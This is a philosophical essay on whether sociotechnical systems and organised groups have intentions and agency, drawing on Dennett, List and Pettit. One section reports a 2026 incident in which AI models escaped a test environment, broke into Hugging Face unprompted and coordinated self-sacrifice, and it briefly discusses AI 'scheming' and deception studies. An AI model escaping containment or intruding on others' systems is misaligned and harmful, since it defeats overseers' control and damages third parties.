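# Attributing intentions and agency to sociotechnical systems

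## Sociotechnical systems, agency, intentions and values

A sociotechnical system consists of people, rules and technical devices whose results depend on all of them together. Examples include a hospital ward, a trading firm, and a welfare office whose staff work from a computer's list of suspected fraud cases. People often talk about these systems as they talk about one another, saying that the office wants to catch cheats or that the firm decided to leave the market. Sometimes this is shorthand for what a minister or a director wanted. But a system can also consistently produce results, over years, that look like the pursuit of a goal even though nobody inside it chose that goal.

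Whether sociotechnical systems can literally have intentions and agency is a question for the philosophy of action, and it matters in practice to anyone who has to decide whom to hold accountable. An obvious test is to ask whether the system has an intention, since intentions are what make human behaviour purposive. Applying the test requires knowing what an intention is, what else agency might consist in, and where in such a system to look.

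### Origin and present use of the term

The term "sociotechnical system" comes from British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London was looking for working practices that raised output without much new capital. Output in the newly nationalised pits had not kept pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism averaged 20 per cent. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that Ken Bamforth, a trainee at the institute and a former miner, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found a new way of working at one seam, the Haighmoor. Small groups of men swapped roles and shifts and managed themselves with little supervision. Accidents were few and output was high. In the rest of the pit, mechanisation had split the work into single tasks, with one man assigned to each and supervisors coordinating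 them. That part of the pit had the industry's usual problems.

Engineers of the time organised work however the machinery seemed to require. Trist concluded that they had a choice, and in 1950 he proposed treating work organisations as socio-technical systems rather than simply as social ones. His best evidence came later, from Durham, where self-governing groups of 40 to 50 men ran a mechanised coal face. They produced 25 per cent more than a comparison face with similar conditions, equipment and personnel, and accidents, sickness and absence were half as common. This is one comparison, and Trist was describing his own team's work, but the National Coal Board did not dispute the results. If they are right, the difference came from how the men and machines were combined.

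Trist's history also contains an early example of language that attributes agency to a system. In the East Midlands, a similar experiment collapsed after a new chairman took over and the union negotiated special pay for the operators of new equipment, which divided the groups. Within a year or two, Trist wrote, "the conventional system reinstated itself". He attributed the setback both to the organisation, through what Donald Schon called "dynamic conservatism", and to the people in it, through unconscious envy of the innovators.

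The Tavistock Institute still works with the idea, and its page *Socio-Technical Systems* lists supermarket self-checkouts among its examples. The term has also spread to engineering, the philosophy of technology and research on AI. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, adopt a scheme with three building blocks: technologies, human agents, and institutions, meaning written or habitual social rules rather than organisations. Systems that include AI also have artificial agents, which adapt to their surroundings but have no intentions, and technical rules, which regulate how those agents interact. The fairness of an algorithm that a government agency uses to find welfare fraud depends partly on the algorithm itself, but also on whether civil servants may depart from its advice, whether the agency puts more weight on finding fraud or on avoiding false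 accusations, and whether citizens can appeal to somebody independent. Kudina and van de Poel add that some sociotechnical systems are, strictly speaking, too complex for anyone to design, so people can only design interventions in them.

They define a system as a set of elements that function together to fulfil a shared goal. This does no harm for a transport network or a bank, but it is awkward because it rules out, by definition, any system without a goal. The looser definition, which requires only that the results depend on all the parts, leaves open whether a system has a goal and whose goal it is.

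### Agents, intentions and values

Most philosophers of action start from an account that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, this account holds that an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. For example, a woman intentionally turns on the light and alerts a burglar without meaning to. Alerting the burglar is still her action, because on this view it is the same event as turning on the light. Bringing about an unintended result can therefore count as an action, provided that somebody intended something.

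On the standard theory, an act is intentional because of its causes. The woman wants light, believes that the switch will give it, and intends to press the switch. These states cause her hand to move and explain why moving it made sense to her. Davidson at first thought that an intention was just a suitable desire and belief, but most specialists now side with Michael Bratman, who took intention to be a separate state. Someone may want both to go out and to stay in, but once she intends to go out, she has settled the matter and plans her evening around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) cites this commitment in denying that intention is merely the strongest desire. An intention commits its holder to an action or an end and guides what she does afterwards.

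Two cases from this literature matter for systems. Davidson imagined a climber who intends to rid himself of the man hanging on his rope by loosening his grip. The intention so unnerves him that his hand slips. He gets the result he intended but has not acted, because the intention caused it in the wrong way. A match between an outcome and someone's wishes therefore proves little unless we know how the wishes led to the outcome. Anscombe described a man whose job is to pump water into a house, and who keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He neither wishes nor intends to hurt the people inside, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he poisons them intentionally, because he knows what the pumping will do. A person can therefore do something intentionally without intending it, at least when the harm is a known by-product of ordinary work.

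Values give an agent a standard for judging its own desires. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in caring about which of their desires move them. A smoker who wants a cigarette, for example, may also want to be free of the craving. Bratman spoke of policies that specify which desires to treat as reasons. A value in this sense applies to more than one goal, and it can rule goals out as well as supply them, as when an honest trader gives up a sale that would require a lie. Kudina and van de Poel also stress that people use values to work through difficult situations, and that the practices they build around a technology then change those values. Attributing values to a system therefore means attributing more than a goal it reliably achieves.

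This is a demanding account, and there are thinner ones:

- Goal pursuit: an agent is anything that directs its resources at a goal and adjusts as conditions change.
- Self-maintenance: an agent is a unified thing that regulates its exchanges with its surroundings so as to stay in existence, as a bacterium does.
- Making a difference: whatever brings about a change in something else exercises agency, which puts agency virtually everywhere.

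In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency as a profile of seven capacities rather than setting a single threshold for it. The capacities, which all come in degrees, are representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to anchor on a reef has a low agency profile, as does a robot vacuum cleaner, while a grain of sand that drifts along the larva's path has none. Chai and Railton also allow that an organised group of agents may be capable of agency in its own right.

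### Three places to look for an intention

Suppose a company delivers restaurant meals in a hilly city. Its routing software offers each order to the courier with the shortest predicted delivery time, and it updates the predictions from past deliveries. Managers pay a weekly bonus to couriers who are nearly always on time, and couriers may refuse orders. In Hillside, a poor district with steep streets and many stairs, deliveries run late, so couriers who want the bonus begin to refuse them. Orders from Hillside then wait longer to be accepted, the predicted times for the district lengthen, and customers who see them order less. Couriers stop waiting nearby because there is little trade, and the delays grow again. After six months hardly anyone in Hillside gets a delivery. A manager notices and pays extra couriers to stand by there for a fortnight, but the software still predicts slow trips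 in the district and offers them orders from the centre instead. By the end of the month the service has lapsed again. To the residents it looks as if the company has decided to leave, although nobody made that decision.

Among the system's members, a courier means to keep her bonus and a manager means to have meals arrive hot, but none of them intends to cut off Hillside. An experienced courier may well foresee that outcome, much like the man at the pump. But unlike his pumping, which is enough to poison a house, her refusal of one order is not enough to close a district. A manager may even dislike Hillside and be glad to see it go, but his wish did not cause the withdrawal, so on the standard theory the withdrawal is not his action.

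The designers and users give a different answer. Engineers set the software to minimise delivery time, and restaurants and customers use the platform to sell and buy hot food. The whole arrangement serves a definite purpose, which is speed. Anyone who infers the system's intention from its design and use will conclude that it intends to deliver quickly, that the residents have mistaken this intention for another, and that the loss of Hillside is a side effect or a fault.

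The remaining candidate is the whole system of software, pay rule, managers and couriers. It takes in information about slow deliveries, shifts effort away from where they occur, and returns to this pattern after a manager disturbs it. No part has the task of keeping couriers out of Hillside, but the whole behaves much as if that were its aim. This may be enough for agency in the thin sense of goal pursuit. The standard theory also requires a state that represents the goal and causes the behaviour in the right way, and it is hard to identify such a state in the platform.

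### Emergence and supervenience

Wholes often have features that their parts lack, and a traffic jam is one example. Researchers in Japan put 22 cars on a 230-metre circular track and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 kilometres an hour. Nothing blocked the road, but small variations in speed grew as drivers braked for the car ahead, until a cluster of halted cars formed. The cluster travelled backwards around the track, although every car only moved forwards.

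The jam's backward movement is an emergent property because the jam as a whole has it, but no single car does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* explains emergence as a combination of dependence and autonomy. A jam needs cars, but no particular ones, and one can understand jams well without knowing anything about engines. Philosophers use "weak emergence" for cases where the physical parts and their arrangement still determine everything that happens. Strong emergence would mean that the whole has fundamentally new powers. Explaining a jam doesn't require strong emergence, and neither does explaining the decline of Hillside, which follows from what couriers, managers and software ordinarily do.

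One set of facts, A, supervenes on another, B, if the B-facts fix the A-facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* summarises this as "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". Two circular roads with the same cars in the same positions at the same speeds have the same traffic jam. The reverse does not hold, since different cars can make an identical jam. Supervenience also depends on which facts are in the base. A molecule-for-molecule forgery of an El Greco has the original's colours and shapes, but not its authorship or price, which depend on the painting's history and the art market.

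Hillside calls for the same care. The withdrawal supervenes on the people involved, the rules, the software and the streets together, not just on those people's intentions. Engineers could change the routing rule so that every courier gets an equal share of slow orders and slow orders don't affect the bonus. Hillside might then get its meals even if everybody's intentions stayed the same. If the platform had an intention of its own, it might depend only on the platform's present make-up, like the painting's colours, or it might depend on how the platform came about, like the painting's authorship.

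Neither emergence nor supervenience determines whether a system is an agent. Traffic jams are emergent, but nobody considers them agents. Almost all philosophers accept that human minds supervene on physical facts in some sense, and humans are still agents.

### Being an agent and being usefully called one

The Hillside residents' association predicts that any extra couriers will be gone within a month, reasoning that the platform "wants out". The prediction comes true, but whether the platform wants anything is a separate question.

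Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as rational and as having beliefs and desires. On the instrumentalist view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with him, it is appropriate to ascribe such states wherever doing so supports successful predictions. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who hold that the ascription is right only if the thing has internal states with the right content. For them, successful prediction is at best a fallible sign of agency. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944 that people readily describe even moving shapes in terms of desires.

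Realists also have to compare explanations. Kim Sterelny has argued that drives, which are simpler mechanisms that need not represent anything, can sometimes explain behaviour as well as desires can. For Hillside, the simpler explanation is a loop in which late deliveries lead to refusals, which lead to longer predicted times. An engineer would want that explanation because it shows which rule to change. The residents' explanation is cruder, but they can use it without seeing the software. A city official might call the platform an agent for another reason, such as needing somebody to fine, and that reason would hold even if the residents' predictions failed.

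## Predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals

The Hillside residents used what Dennett called the intentional stance, though they had no name for it. He claimed that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively in this way really does have beliefs and desires. If he is right, we can tell whether a company has intentions by checking how well such predictions turn out, without searching it for an inner state that resembles a human intention.

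### The steps of the method

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) compared three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one predicts from the thing's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does who knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that prediction fails and only the physical stance works.

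The intentional stance is useful when even the design is too complicated or too well hidden to work from. It has four steps:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out in the same way what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do whatever furthers those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Interpreters attribute the beliefs a system ought to have, rather than making up whatever beliefs happen to fit. Dennett's rule is to attribute belief in all the truths relevant to the system's interests that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually starts from true ones. For example, a man may believe a lie because he correctly believes that a clever and normally honest friend told it to him. Interpreters also attribute basic desires, which for people include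 survival, food and comfort, and desires for whatever the system believes is a good means to these. They first assume that the system is perfectly rational, then lower that assumption as the evidence requires.

Predictions made this way are coarse. In a typical chess position, they narrow the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. They may show with some confidence that a stock trader will not buy shares in utilities today, but they won't give her exact orders.

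### Real patterns

Treating a system as having beliefs and goals may predict its behaviour by luck, or be useful without being true. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to explain what the intentional stance gets right about the world. He started with a picture of 900 dots that shows five black squares on a white ground, with some dots in the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but one can instead describe the squares and list the wrong dots. With the most economical code, listing nine wrong dots takes about 70 bits and listing 225 takes about 725, so this method is still shorter. If 450 dots are wrong, the picture looks like pure noise, and the list takes about 895 bits, so adding the description of the squares removes any saving. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has found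 that description. Someone who has found it can also win money by betting on what comes next, which nobody has managed to do using astrology.

Dennett's second example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. With this rule, someone can build a working computer out of cells that could run a chess program. An observer who wanted to predict the program's next move could apply the rule to a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. She could also work out White's best move and predict that the program will make it. The second method is sometimes wrong, since the program may play badly, but it saves an enormous amount of work. In Dennett's view, the same kind of saving justifies describing people in terms of beliefs and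 desires.

Jerry Fodor objected that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them. Dennett replied that many small processes can jointly produce an orderly pattern even if none of them has that order in it. This implies that a firm could have a goal that isn't written in any document and that no director has in mind. But a pattern can compress data without being evidence of agency. The five squares are a real pattern and nobody takes them for an agent, and "no couriers go to Hillside" compresses thousands of delivery records without mentioning a belief or a desire. Compression supports an attribution of agency only if the language of beliefs and desires compresses the data more than simpler descriptions do.

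### Firms and states

List (2021) reports in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that theorists of group agency, including Deborah Tollefsen, think firms and other organised collectives pass Dennett's test. Suppose a discount shop opens opposite a branch of a supermarket chain. An outsider who assumes the chain is rational would expect it to know the discounter's publicly displayed prices, to know that its own sales are falling, and to want profit. She would then predict that it will cut prices on milk and bread, which customers compare, and leave the price of spices alone.

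Nobody could make this prediction from the physics of the building. An employee with the chain's pricing manual can make better predictions than the outsider by taking the design stance, because she can name the 200 products on which managers must match a competitor. But she cannot learn from the manual what will happen if matching prices begins to lose money. The outsider can predict that the chain will rewrite the manual. If it does, and if other chains with quite different manuals do the same, then describing what firms want captures something that the manuals leave out. List gives a similar example from politics, where scholars model the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as two rational players in a game.

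The delivery platform is a harder case, because two interpretations fit its record. The residents think it wants to avoid Hillside. An engineer thinks it wants fast deliveries and believes that Hillside is slow. If the city builds a public lift beside the steepest stairs, both would expect the couriers to stay away at first, since the platform has had almost no recent deliveries from which to learn about the lift. Once someone enters the new travel times by hand, the engineer predicts that the couriers will return, and the residents predict that they won't. If the couriers do return, the residents will have predicted the platform's behavior correctly for months while attributing the wrong desire to it.

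### The indispensability argument

Talk about what Microsoft or the Catholic Church wants could be shorthand for what its managers or its clergy want. List's argument against this reading has two premises:

- Premise 1: we cannot make sense of the behaviour of certain organised collectives without ascribing intentional agency to them.
- Premise 2: if explaining an entity's behaviour requires ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has the property.

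It follows that we have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are intentional agents.

List supports Premise 1 with examples from the social sciences. Economists' theory of the firm and "realist" theories of international relations apply the same rational-actor models to firms and states that others apply to individuals. He adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the model better than any human being does. These examples show that social scientists use such explanations, but not that they need them. Dennett called the perfectly rational, perfectly informed market agent an oversimplification that people keep because it is convenient, even with a high error rate.

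The premise is most plausible where firms with very different internal arrangements respond to the same pressure in the same way, as in the supermarket example. Explaining each firm's response by its own rules would miss what the firms have in common. The premise is much weaker for Hillside, where the engineer's loop already explains both the withdrawal and its return. List excludes from the argument pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, and also workers on strike, who act jointly but are still the agents as individuals. A group whose members disagree can still qualify if the ascription is needed to explain what the group does.

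Premise 2 comes from a general view about how to decide what exists, which philosophers call the natural or naturalistic ontological attitude. On this view, we should accept whatever our best scientific theories cannot do without. People believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields on these grounds. But good explanations also use idealisations. Engineers explain how water flows through a pipe by treating it as a continuous fluid, and in practice they could hardly do otherwise, but water consists of molecules. List can answer that the justification is only provisional, and that chemistry gives us a special reason to withdraw it for water. Whether there is a similar reason for firms depends on what beliefs are. Someone who thinks only conscious beings can have beliefs will say there is. The burden of proof is therefore on the sceptic, at least for the collectives that satisfy Premise 1, but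 the argument does not explain what being an agent consists in.

### Evidence of agency, or agency itself

Dennett and Tollefsen are interpretivists, who hold that being an agent just is being successfully interpretable as one. List, a realist, disagrees and treats successful interpretation only as good evidence of agency. In his view, an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both.

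Interpretivists and realists would disagree about an imaginary grain-trading office. Its clerks follow an enormous book that lists which order to place after every possible sequence of prices. Whoever wrote the book is dead, and the clerks understand none of it. Outsiders predict the office's trades very well by assuming that it wants profit and expects prices to rise after a bad harvest. An interpretivist concludes from this success that the office does have that desire and that expectation. A realist who opens the book finds only price sequences paired with orders, and nothing that represents profit or a harvest, and so concludes that the successful predictions were misleading evidence of beliefs and goals.

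Dennett's partial answer to such cases was that his test, although it looks only at behaviour, severely restricts what can be inside a system that passes it. A book covering every situation a versatile trader might meet would be impossibly long, so any real office that traded that well would need a more compact way of keeping track of the world. The two views may therefore agree about most systems that anyone could build.

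A user who tells a language model to play a swindler can predict its messages by treating the swindler as having a plan. Dung and Thormann (2026) ask whether models that appear to deceive are only playing a role or have mental states of their own. They find the two hard to separate by experiment, partly because good role-play resembles intentional behaviour and partly because it is often unclear what the role-play theory predicts. An interpretivist can say that if no pattern of behaviour separates the two, there is no further fact to find. A realist would still consider the question open and would need to study the mechanism behind the behaviour to answer it.

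### Thermostats

If a system has beliefs whenever we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals, then a thermostat believes that the room is cold and wants it warmer. A lectern also seems to qualify, because we can predict that it will stay put by supposing it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett, who used both examples, excluded the lectern because this interpretation adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, and chose the beliefs and desires to match.

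Dennett held that belief comes in degrees, with the thermostat at the very bottom. It has perhaps half a dozen states that one could call beliefs, and they are hardly about anything. If someone connects the same device to a water tank or a train, the state that "meant" cold now "means" a low water level or a low speed. Dennett then imagined giving it eyes to recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition ties its inner states more closely to rooms and heating, until it would no longer work as the controller of anything else. It becomes natural to say that the device has beliefs about heat only at that point.

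Thormann (2026) addresses this problem by distinguishing thin states from full beliefs and intentions. A thermostat has thin states, "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", about room temperature. Full beliefs must be more accurate and coherent, and full intentions must also involve planning, abstraction and ends distant from the present situation. The delivery platform is much closer to having full beliefs than a thermostat is, since it predicts times for every district and revises them. But "g-beliefs" and "g-desires" still describe its states better than "intentions" does, because its routing software could send out plumbers as easily as meals and nothing in it plans to keep Hillside empty.

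### Dependence on the observer

Robert Nozick raised a different objection. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the particles alone, without needing to treat us as believers. If having beliefs means being predictable by observers who treat us as believers, we seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of observers with limited minds.

Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real regularity if they foresaw each movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he ordered 500 shares in General Motors, but didn't see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. That regularity exists whether or not they notice it. An observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it then works is an objective fact.

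This answers Nozick, but it doesn't make every attribution objective. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman differently but agree about most of what she will do. Where they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and neither can find a pattern in his mistakes that would let him improve. Dennett held that no deeper fact shows which of them has described her real beliefs, even if they disagree about a matter of life and death. Entering new travel times by hand could separate the two interpretations of the delivery platform, so that case was different. But if no test can separate the interpretation that a company meant to cause a harm from the interpretation that it did not, Dennett's theory provides no hidden fact to decide between them, and anyone who has to choose must do so for practical reasons.

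### Seeing intention where there is none

People also adopt the intentional stance without deciding to. In 1944 Heider and Simmel showed students a short silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with an opening flap. They asked one group of 34 to write down what happened. Only one of these students described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, and nearly all the others described the shapes as living beings, usually people. Viewers saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape, according to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026). Later experiments produced similar impressions with even simpler motion.

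The experiment shows how little it takes to create an impression of intention. It is less damaging to Dennett's theory, because his test is successful prediction, not the impression. One could stop the film at intervals, ask viewers to predict the next movement, and compare their answers with those of someone who only extrapolates speed and direction. The viewers might well do better, since the film-makers moved the shapes to suggest a story. Their predictions would then track real intentions, but the film-makers' rather than the triangle's. One could similarly mistake a founder's intentions for those of an organisation whose behaviour carries out the founder's plan.

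Freire and colleagues review several explanations of the tendency to attribute intentions and agency. Justin Barrett proposes that evolution favoured false alarms because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator is much less dangerous than overlooking a predator. Language is an especially strong trigger. Users credited even ELIZA, an early chatbot with very simple rules, with understanding. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reply that this impression soon wears off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with today's models. Freire and colleagues are not persuaded, because models can become less accurate over a long conversation and better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

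Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, observes that people keep describing language models as knowing and wanting things even when they are sure that the models have no inner life. She hypothesizes that our brains still treat fluent conversation as a sign of a living body with something to lose, because until recently only such bodies could converse fluently. If she is right, changing the interface will do more to change this habit than educating the user. Dennett came to worry about the effect too, and Crooked Timber (2023) quotes his warning that AI lets anybody make "counterfeit people".

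*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers read too many human traits into their animals, relied on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory. A study of a company's intentions could have the same faults if it collects striking episodes and never counts failed predictions.

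### The 2026 dispute over AI agents

The intentional stance became a subject of public argument in July 2026. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that OpenAI models had escaped from an offline test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had not told them to do this and did not find out for several days. In late August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a "plain English" account of the events. According to *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026), Patel called groups of agents "civilizations" and wrote that individual agents "felt" time pass and "wanted" things.

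The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading", and Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, agreed. Hurley found that critics worry such language goes beyond the evidence, draws blame away from companies, and encourages people to grant AI systems an unearned moral standing. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, answered that too little anthropomorphism has parallel dangers, because people who think of these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more passive and less clever than they are.

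*Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (Goedecke, 2026) makes the case closest to Dennett's. During the attack, some agents persuaded others to sacrifice themselves, a hierarchy of planners and executors formed, and some agents argued or refused to cooperate. Goedecke argues that thinking of the agents as broadly human-like explains all this at once, whereas thinking of them as mere programs requires a new theory for each behaviour. He does not claim that they have human thoughts, and compares them to Amazon, which can usefully be described as wanting or fearing something even if no individual there does.

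Beliefs and desires are easy to fit to a known outcome, as with the lectern, so explanations given after the attack are weaker evidence than forecasts made before it. Goedecke points to a 2009 discussion that arguably anticipated coordinated, self-sacrificing agents. That is some evidence, but it is far less specific than a prediction of what a particular set of agents would do next. The human-like description also has a stronger competitor than the one he considers, which is an account of how developers trained the models, what tasks they set, and what the test environment allowed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* uses both kinds of description when it attributes the break-in to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

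Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, recommends using the intentional and design stances together. He finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, but then asks where the "trying" came from and what the designers were trying to make the model do. He criticizes the view that only the first question matters, which he thinks lets companies shift accountability from their design decisions to the machine. He also rejects a strict design stance, because designers do not control every output and text that runs code has effects in the world whether or not anything intended them.

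Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But he argues that others currently impose these purposes on them, whereas living things have purposes of their own. An observer could predict both kinds of agent equally well from the intentional stance, but to find out whose purposes a system is pursuing, she would also have to look at where those purposes came from.

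## Organised groups as agents

The people who work in a company have purposes of their own. *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, asks when such people also make up a further agent. They answer that the group must have representations, goals and a capacity to act on them, the three conditions that List sets for any agent, human or not. The conditions do not mention consciousness or specify where the representations and goals must be located. A hospital's belief that it is short of blood might consist of a number in a stock database, if the number changes when the stock does and a low number leads someone to order more.

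### Crowds, strikes and companies

List told Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, that a crowd flowing through a public space may have emergent properties without being a group agent. Its density may rise and fall in waves, but one person is going to the station and another to lunch, and nothing in the crowd represents a destination for the whole crowd.

Strikers are harder to exclude because they do have a common goal. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, borrows a contrast from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. People who run to the same shelter in a storm each intend only to keep dry, whereas early humans hunting an antelope intended to hunt it together, took different roles, and knew that the others knew this. Strikers resemble the hunters. List still holds that the agents in a strike are the individual workers, because common intentions and a joint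 effect are not enough for a group agent. If the employer offers 4 per cent, each striker judges the offer, but the strike has no judgment of its own beyond these, and it collapses once enough strikers go back to work.

A union's negotiating committee may accept a 4 per cent pay offer under the union's rules although many members would have refused it, and the agreement still holds next year, when the committee has new members. Such an organisation, unlike a strike, has what the philosopher Peter French, in work published in 1979 and 1984, called a corporate internal decision structure. The structure consists of a chart of positions that determines who may decide what, and a set of rules for recognising when a decision belongs to the corporation and not merely to the people who made it.

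Suppose three directors of a steel company vote to buy a mine. One wants a bigger dividend, one wants to spite a rival, and one wants the meeting to end. On French's view, if they vote in a properly called meeting and the purchase fits the company's policy of securing its own ore, the company has bought the mine in order to secure ore, even if no director cared about that. If the same three agree on the purchase over dinner, the company has not made a decision. French was extending the idea that an action is intentional under some description, so the same event can be described both as a director raising his hand to end a meeting and as a company carrying out its policy.

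The delivery company that abandoned Hillside has a decision structure too. Its managers used it to adopt the routing software and the punctuality bonus, but nobody used it to withdraw from the district, so on French's account the withdrawal was not a corporate decision. List's conditions cover more than formal decisions, so the software's predictions can count as the company's belief that Hillside is slow, and the target the software minimises can count as the company's desire for speed. The withdrawal is then a by-product of what the company believes and wants. List's conditions are also more useful when the official chart is out of date. If every manager ignores a written policy of putting safety first, the policy is a poor guide to what the firm wants.

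### A claim that every member rejects

A group's attitudes need not be its members' attitudes, even averaged or put to a vote, as a small example shows. Suppose a council replaces a household's boiler if the applicant lives in the borough, her income is under a limit, and the old boiler is beyond repair. Two officers and a software model each judge all three conditions for one application as follows.

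| | Lives in borough | Income under limit | Boiler beyond repair | Should get a boiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second officer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Software model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three judges reject the claim, but each finds a different condition unmet, so every condition passes by two votes to one. If the council counts votes on the claim itself, it refuses to pay by three votes to none. If it counts votes on each condition and then applies its own rule, it has to pay for the boiler.

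If the council refuses the application, as everyone recommends, it will be unable to tell the applicant which condition she failed, because for each condition a majority holds that she met it. The council would be saying that she meets all three conditions, that anyone who meets them gets a boiler, and that she does not get one. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In a passage that Spiegel quotes, they write that people who follow majority opinion on several connected questions may end up "committed to conflicting courses of action". An organisation that has to give reasons and treat the next applicant the same way cannot go on contradicting itself like this for long.

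One solution is the premise-based procedure, in which the group votes only on the conditions and derives the conclusion from the results. The council then approves a claim that every one of its judges rejects, even though they all understood the rules and reported their views accurately.

A council might choose this procedure simply because it makes fewer of the mistakes the council cares about. Suppose each judge is right about each condition 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. An applicant who meets all three conditions gets her boiler about 72 per cent of the time if the judges vote on the conditions, but only 52 per cent of the time if they vote on the claim. However, voting on the conditions also raises the chance that an applicant who fails one condition gets a boiler by mistake, from about 4 per cent to 8 per cent.

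None of this requires the software model to have beliefs. The example uses only the model's yes and no outputs, and would work equally well with three models or three officers.

### The impossibility theorem

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that majority voting is not the only culprit. Their theorem covers any rule that turns the judgments of two or more members on connected questions into judgments of the group. The questions must include at least two premises and a conclusion that depends on them, such as "all the conditions hold", along with the denial of each. No rule can then satisfy all of the following:

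- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of judgments that members might submit, as long as each member is consistent.
- Collective rationality: the group accepts either a statement or its denial on every question, and never accepts statements that cannot all be true.
- Anonymity: all members count equally, so the result stays the same if two members swap their judgments.
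- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on the members' judgments on that same statement, and it depends on them in the same way for every statement.

The proof is short for the council's three judges. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether the council accepts a statement depends only on how many judges support it, and that the same numbers must suffice for every statement. If two judges support a statement, one supports its denial, and the council must accept exactly one of the two. So either two supporters suffice or one does, but not both.

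Suppose two supporters are enough for a statement to pass. In the boiler case all three conditions pass, so to stay consistent the council must approve the claim, even though no judge supports it. If one supporter is enough, consider an application where each judge accepts only one condition, and each accepts a different one. All three conditions pass again, so the council must again approve a claim that no judge supports. Either way, a statement with no supporters must pass, so its denial, which has three supporters, must fail.

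But if all three judges consider an applicant a resident with too high an income, "She lives in the borough" fails although all three support it, and "She should get a boiler" passes although none of them do. The council then gives a boiler to somebody it considers a non-resident, which its own rule forbids.

A group can avoid this result by giving up any one of its conditions. The council could let the first officer decide everything, which violates anonymity. It could leave some questions undecided, which violates collective rationality. It could accept a condition or a claim only if all three judges do. This rule is consistent and would turn down this applicant, but it violates systematicity because one vote is enough to establish that she is not a resident, while three are needed to establish that she is. The premise-based procedure also violates systematicity, because it decides the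 claim without counting votes on it. In 2007 Franz Dietrich and List showed that when the questions are more densely connected, even weaker conditions can be met only by rules that make one member a dictator.

The theorem undermines the method of finding out what a group thinks by asking its members the same question and combining their answers. All three judges would tell an investigator that this applicant should not get a boiler, yet the council will pay. They would give the same answers if they all thought the applicant lived elsewhere, but then the council would refuse. The judges' opinions of the claim therefore don't determine the council's decision, and they aren't needed to reach it, because the votes on the conditions settle it. List and Pettit call the council's verdict "autonomous" in both senses.

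This autonomy is limited, because the judges' nine votes on the conditions and the council's rule together still determine the verdict, and anyone who knows both can work it out. An investigator should therefore collect the members' judgments on all the connected questions and find out how the organisation combines them. The theorem also does not show that the council is an agent, since a spreadsheet could tally the nine votes and return the same verdict. A group needs some way to keep its judgments consistent if it is to meet the three conditions on agency, but having one does not give it goals or the means to pursue them.

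### The individualist reply

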